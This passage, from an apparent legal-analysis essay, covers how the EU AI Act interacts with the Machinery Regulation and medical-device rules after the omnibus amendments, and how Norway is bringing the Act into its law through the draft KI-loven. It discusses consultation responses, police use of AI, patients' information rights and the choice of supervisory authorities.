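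In the case of the recruitment program, a national authority supervises the program itself, the Commission supervises the underlying language model, and a data protection authority supervises the use of applicants' data. If the program's provider and the model's developer belong to the same corporate group, the omnibus generally transfers supervision of the program to the AI Office. An employer outside the group stays under national supervision. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The authorities have had little time to use these powers, since most of the relevant articles began to apply only in August 2026.

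### A hospital robot and two laws

*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) examines how the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies to robots that use AI. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 2027. It refers to autonomy and self-evolving behaviour rather than "artificial intelligence", so it does not need to define AI, but manufacturers still have to work out whether their machines also fall under the AI Act.

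The Machinery Regulation would cover the whole of a hospital robot that carries medicines and learns from its sensors when to slow down or stop for people. Because the self-learning stopping function protects people from injury and requires an outside check, Article 6(1) of the AI Act as originally adopted made that function a high-risk AI system, so both laws applied to it. Other software on the robot could fall under the AI Act separately. For example, Annex III would make a program that prioritised emergency patients high-risk whatever hardware it ran on.

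The two laws overlap most clearly on human oversight. Like Article 14 of the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation requires ways to supervise an autonomous machine. Hospital staff must be able to see when the robot is behaving wrongly and correct or stop it. Mahler notes that the details differ, so the manufacturer might build one control panel but still have to check it against both laws.

The Machinery Regulation goes further on one point by also requiring the manufacturer to consider the psychological effects on the robot's operator. It is unclear whether this requirement covers bystanders. Leaving them out would be serious in a hospital, where a machine that nurses find ordinary may frighten a confused patient. Mahler considers such assessments essential in practice.

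The rules on record-keeping fit together less well. The Machinery Regulation requires the robot to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for a year. Under Article 19 of the AI Act, providers must keep their systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Mahler expects the difference to cause practical problems, although a company can meet both minimums by keeping both kinds of record for a year. The GDPR creates a harder problem because it forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. If the robot's records identify patients or nurses, the manufacturer has to reconcile this open-ended limit with the Machinery Regulation's fixed year. Unlike the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation does not acknowledge the GDPR's limit in its retention rule.

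The omnibus has since removed much of this double regulation by moving machinery to Section B. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The Commission must carry AI Act requirements over into the Machinery Regulation, including those on oversight, logs, quality management and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those developed under the AI Act.

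Mahler's account of when both laws apply is therefore out of date for the stopping function, but not for a triage program on the same robot. His comparison of the requirements is still useful because the Commission now has to combine them in one text. For example, the Commission could settle the retention periods and explain how they fit with the GDPR. The list of provisions it must carry over omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. The manufacturer will have to make oversight of the robot possible, but unless other rules fill the gap, the hospital will have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent people to oversee it.

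Mahler thought it sensible to begin with physical safety, as the Machinery Regulation does, and build a broader framework as robots moved from factories into everyday life, since safety rules alone do not deal with matters such as patients' dignity and autonomy.

Mathias Hauglid and Mahler wrote about medical chatbots in 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, whether such software counts as a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its manufacturer intends. A chatbot sold to help diagnose patients can be a medical device, but a general chatbot does not become one merely because people ask it about their symptoms. The omnibus left medical devices in Section A, so the maker of a diagnostic chatbot that needs an outside check must still comply with both laws directly, as Mahler's robot maker once had to.

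## Advice to the lawmaker: bringing the AI Act into Norwegian law

A Norwegian company that makes a diagnostic chatbot also has to find out which of these rules apply in Norway. As of December 2026, the AI Act is not part of Norwegian law. The draft statute that the six Oslo scholars commented on in 2025 would incorporate it.

### How an EU regulation reaches Norway

Before an EU regulation applies in Norway, the EEA Joint Committee, where the EU meets Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, must add it to the EEA Agreement. Norway must then make it national law. Article 7 of the agreement requires Norway to adopt the regulation as it stands, apart from any adaptations the Joint Committee has agreed.

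This serves the principle of homogeneity, under which EEA rules should have the same content as the corresponding EU rules, and courts and authorities should apply them in the same way. A company in Bergen should face the same requirements as one in Hamburg. Homogeneity also limits what advice to the Norwegian government can achieve. Mahler's proposal to rename high-risk systems, for example, would have to go to the EU's lawmakers, because the Norwegian ministry cannot change the Act's categories.

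Some adaptations are unavoidable. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces a December 2024 ministry note that singles out the Commission's exclusive powers over general-purpose models. If the Commission could act directly against a Norwegian developer, Norway would be transferring public authority to an institution of a union it does not belong to. The ministry saw the same problem in the EU-level supervision of systems whose provider also develops the underlying model, and the omnibus has since extended that supervision. Norway will also make its consent in the Joint Committee conditional on approval by the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, because the Act requires new legislation and has budgetary consequences.

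### The draft KI-loven and its delays

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance sent out its draft KI-loven on 30 June 2025 and gave the public three months to respond. The draft would make the EU regulation apply as Norwegian law and add what the regulation leaves to each country, such as the choice of supervisors. It would also let the government issue more detailed rules later and extend the law to Svalbard and the continental shelf. In its response, Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, lists the points on which the ministry especially wanted views, including the supervisors' independence and whether public bodies should face fines.

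The government had already chosen the main institutions. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) names Nkom as coordinating supervisor and contact point for the EU. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, also handles accreditation under the AI Act. KI-Norge, a new unit in the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, gives advice, and companies can try out AI systems in a sandbox. Karianne Tung, the minister at the time, said Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU" and aimed for the law to take effect in late summer 2026.

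That date passed without a bill. Tung said in August that the government hoped to present one in spring 2027, depending on the EEA negotiations (Digi.no, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, 2026). On 30 October, under a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, the government opened a second consultation, on the omnibus amendments (Teige, *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*, 2026). On 1 December, Europalov still listed no decision by the Joint Committee. The law firm BAHR thinks the law is unlikely to enter into force before mid-2027.

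So far the delay has affected people in Norway less than it might have, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. A Norwegian law that took effect in mid-2027 would still precede those rules. Until such a law takes effect, Norway lacks the Act's bans and transparency duties, although the GDPR, the criminal code and copyright law already apply to AI.

The Act can already bind Norwegian companies when the output of their AI systems is used in the EU. BAHR's *The EU AI Act* gives the example of a fund manager in Norway that uses an AI system to help it communicate with EU investors. Similarly, a Norwegian firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Stockholm will have to follow the high-risk rules once they apply. Those rules won't cover applicants the same program ranks for a job in Oslo until KI-loven takes effect.

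### Can Norway go further than the Act?

The six researchers answered the consultation on 30 September 2025, its last day, and signed as individuals. Mahler, Esayas and the doctoral fellow Lars Arnesen worked at the centre, and Live Sunniva Hjort had been a researcher there. Øystein Flø Baste was a doctoral fellow in the university's public law department, and Malcolm Langford was deputy director of TRUST, a centre for trustworthy AI.

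The ministry had written that the Act leaves only limited scope for national adaptation, and had pointed to provisions that expressly allow it. The University of Oslo researchers wanted to know what scope there was outside those provisions. They accepted that the Act is, as a starting point, fully harmonising, which means that countries may not add their own requirements to what it regulates. In their view, Norway could still restrict the use of AI in particular sectors or give affected people more rights. They cited Italy, which has used this freedom to clarify matters that EU law does not fully harmonise. Its Law 132 of 2025, for example, gives patients a right to know about the use of AI in their care.

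Whether this works depends on what the national rule regulates. According to the Act's first recital, countries may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. If Norway demanded an extra bias test before anyone could sell a recruitment program, it would be adding to the Act's product requirements. A duty on hospitals to inform patients is easier to defend, because it belongs to health law and does not keep any product off the market. Limits on when a welfare office may rely on AI fall in between, since the recital also mentions use. The researchers did not propose a test for such cases, but asked the ministry to indicate where the limits are.

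The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) found a firmer basis for one stricter rule in Article 5(5), which lets countries adopt tighter laws on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces). In *Nasjonal implementering av KI-forordningen* (2025), the council interprets this as covering more than the police and calls for a national ban. The industry body TEK Norge wanted a law as close to the EU text as possible, with no additional Norwegian requirements. That would be simplest for companies that sell in several countries, but homogeneity does not oblige Norway to give up a freedom that EU countries have under the same Act.

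### What the AI Convention adds

The ministry also asked whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention, and assumed that KI-loven would be enough to comply with it. It had found that Norwegian law does not always meet two of the convention's duties. People must be able to complain effectively to an authority, and they must be told when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a human. The ministry thought Articles 85 and 50 of the Act would fill these gaps. For the convention's other requirements in the public sector, it relied largely on the Public Administration Act and sector laws, whose general rules on handling cases imply much of what the convention requires.

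The researchers agreed that Articles 85 and 50 of the AI Act largely meet the convention's requirements, but objected that the ministry had not examined Article 86. Under Article 14 of the convention, people must get relevant information about AI systems that can significantly affect their human rights. The information must be good enough for them to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. Two rules in the AI Act provide for such information. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when high-risk systems are used in decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Both rules cover only the uses listed in Annex III, and Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure.

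Medical devices come under Annex I instead. Suppose a hospital uses an AI device to read scans, and a doctor follows its advice and orders no further tests. The device may be high-risk, but the patient has no right to be told about it under Article 26(11) and no right to an explanation under Article 86. Article 22 of the GDPR may not help either, because a doctor made the decision. If a triage program puts another patient at the back of the emergency queue, that patient can have both rights, because Annex III lists emergency triage. The first patient could complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but has little reason to do so without knowing that AI was involved.

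This reading of the Act is convincing, and it is hard to see a principled reason for treating the two patients differently. But it does not prove that Norway would breach the convention, because a state can fulfil a treaty through any of its laws, and Norwegian health legislation already gives patients a right to information about their condition and treatment. The researchers acknowledged that existing statutes can be read to cover information about AI, but they considered such rights unclear and unpredictable. They therefore wanted the ministry to review the sector laws, which they had not done themselves.

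The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet) found a different gap, in the Act's requirements for the product itself. Its *Høringssvar til KI-loven* (2025) describes a medical system whose provider specifies high accuracy for patients with light skin and low accuracy for those with darker skin. The system could meet the Act's requirements and still discriminate if patients with darker skin got worse care as a result. Telling those patients about the system would not make it more accurate. The Ombud also criticised the self-assessment in Article 6(3).

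### Police use of AI

The EEA Agreement does not cover police and criminal justice cooperation. The ministry therefore concluded that several of the Act's provisions fall outside the agreement where they concern law enforcement, and that Norway could decide for itself whether to adopt similar rules.

| Provision | What it restricts | The ministry's view |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | Predicting crime by profiling people | Already unlawful for the police |
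| Article 5(1)(g) | Using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions | No new ban needed; existing rules on police data suffice for sorting lawfully obtained material |
| Article 5(1)(h) and 5(2)–(6) | Real-time remote biometric identification in public places | Already unlawful for the police |
| Article 26(10) | Identifying people afterwards, for instance from recordings | Norway should add safeguards of its own |

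The argument that these practices are already unlawful rests on the principle of legality. Under the Norwegian constitution and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the police need clear statutory authority for intrusive surveillance. No Norwegian statute authorises them to profile citizens to predict future crimes or to run live facial recognition in the street, so the ministry saw no need to prohibit either.

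The researchers largely agreed with this account of Norwegian law, but they still recommended writing the Act's bans into KI-loven or the Police Act. They thought this would make the law clearer and show that Norway supports the same limits as the EU. Written bans would add little protection against a future Storting, which could repeal them as easily as it could give the police new powers. They would mainly help police officers and citizens, who would no longer have to infer that a practice is banned because no law permits it. For biometric sorting, where the ministry believes the police need no separate authority, a written ban could do more. But Article 5(1)(g) makes exceptions for lawfully acquired data and law enforcement, so copying it would leave much of this sorting legal.

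The researchers were more critical of how the ministry had drawn the boundary. The ministry's paper stated without further support that justice and home affairs are not part of EEA cooperation. The researchers replied that Norway's freedom in this area has limits, and that the ministry should check whether leaving out parts of the Act would conflict with the EEA principle of homogeneity. The term "law enforcement" is also vague, and some administrative agencies probably think they do it too. An agency that investigates benefit fraud, for instance, would need to know whether its work counts. The researchers suggested that KI-loven should expressly let the government extend the law enforcement rules to Norway, as the draft already did for Svalbard.

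Datatilsynet, the data protection authority, went further by proposing that Norway adopt the entire Act, including the parts outside the EEA Agreement, and ban remote biometric identification nationally, according to MLex's *Norway’s DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). Norway's human rights institution (NIM) was positive about the government's proposal, but its *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025) notes that limits on the police may follow from the AI Convention and the European Convention on Human Rights anyway. The ministry had doubted that the AI Convention requires rules as detailed as the Act's. The Oslo researchers did not dispute this directly, but proposed using the convention's principles as guidance for the police. They also cited a 2020 resolution by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly that recommends a public register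 of all public-sector AI systems.

### Supervision and slow clarification

In *Forvaltningsstruktur for KI-forordningen* (2024), DFØ, the government's agency for public management, compared Nkom, Datatilsynet and the Digitalisation Agency as possible coordinators. It recommended Nkom, although Datatilsynet had more experience with personal data and automated decisions. It also advised against creating a new authority and suggested reviewing the arrangement after it had been in place for some time.

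The researchers saw no obvious problems with Nkom as contact point. They noted that Finland had also chosen its communications authority and Denmark its digitalisation agency, while Luxembourg had chosen its data protection authority, a choice that puts more weight on independence. The ministry wanted Nkom to supervise the uses in Annex III that no other authority covers. The researchers suggested involving specialists in some of these uses, such as the Labour Inspection Authority or the Anti-Discrimination Tribunal for recruitment and an education agency for admissions. They also supported the ministry's emphasis on coordination and proposed formal agreements or networks so that authorities share information and do not inspect the same system twice.

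Other respondents were less comfortable with this division of work. The welfare directorate, Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet (2025), supported most of the draft but worried that sector supervisors would interpret the same rules differently. In *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse*, the Norwegian lawyers' association, Juristforbundet, accepts Nkom as coordinator but wants strong sector supervisors and further study of a separate AI authority. The Ombud insisted that whoever supervises must understand both bias in AI systems and discrimination law. For example, a telecoms regulator assessing a recruitment program has had little reason to learn how employers discriminate.

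Good supervision alone would not make the law clear. The researchers expected that, as with the GDPR, years could pass before a court settled what a provision of the AI Act means. The SCHUFA judgment on automated decisions, for instance, came more than five years after the GDPR began to apply. Meanwhile, much of the practical learning will happen during the certification of high-risk systems, which will not be public. Two assessment bodies could judge similar medical devices differently without other manufacturers, patients or researchers finding out. The problem may be worse for recruitment programs, because their providers assess their own systems.

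Europalov lists a request for the Court of Justice to interpret the Act, sent on 28 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force. The researchers asked the ministry to consider how Norway could deal with such uncertainty about what the Act means, but did not propose a mechanism.

The researchers had more specific advice about language. The draft calls a deployer *idriftsetter*, which in Norwegian IT contracts suggests the one-off job of getting a system running. A hospital might think its duties end when the system goes live, although most of them start then. The researchers considered *bruker* ("user") as an alternative, but noted that readers might confuse the hospital with the individuals who use the system.

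### What became of the advice

The ministry has not presented a bill, so it is too early to say whether it will follow the researchers. The consultation drew close to 150 responses, and several overlap with the Oslo one, so even a bill that adopted the bans on police use would not prove that the six researchers had persuaded the ministry.

The nearest thing to a follow-up is the Ministry of Justice's proposal of 21 November 2025 for rules on police use of AI to identify people from recordings after the event. *Høringssvar 16. januar 2026* (2026), from KK-utvalget, the committee that oversees police wiretapping, indicates that the proposal started from the AI Act's level of protection. This fits what the researchers had supported, but the government had already announced the idea in its June consultation paper. The Ombud, Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2026), repeated its scepticism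 because the technology is often less accurate for minorities. Europalov lists the consultation, which closed in January 2026, but no resulting bill.

The response identifies a gap in patients' rights but does not weigh the burden of closing it. To act on that advice, the ministry would need to know how many AI devices Norwegian hospitals use, how much staff time the explanations would take, and whether patients would use those explanations. The burden would also depend on who has to act. A hospital might only need to add a sentence to its appointment letters, but a manufacturer that had to build a special version for Norway might decide not to sell there.
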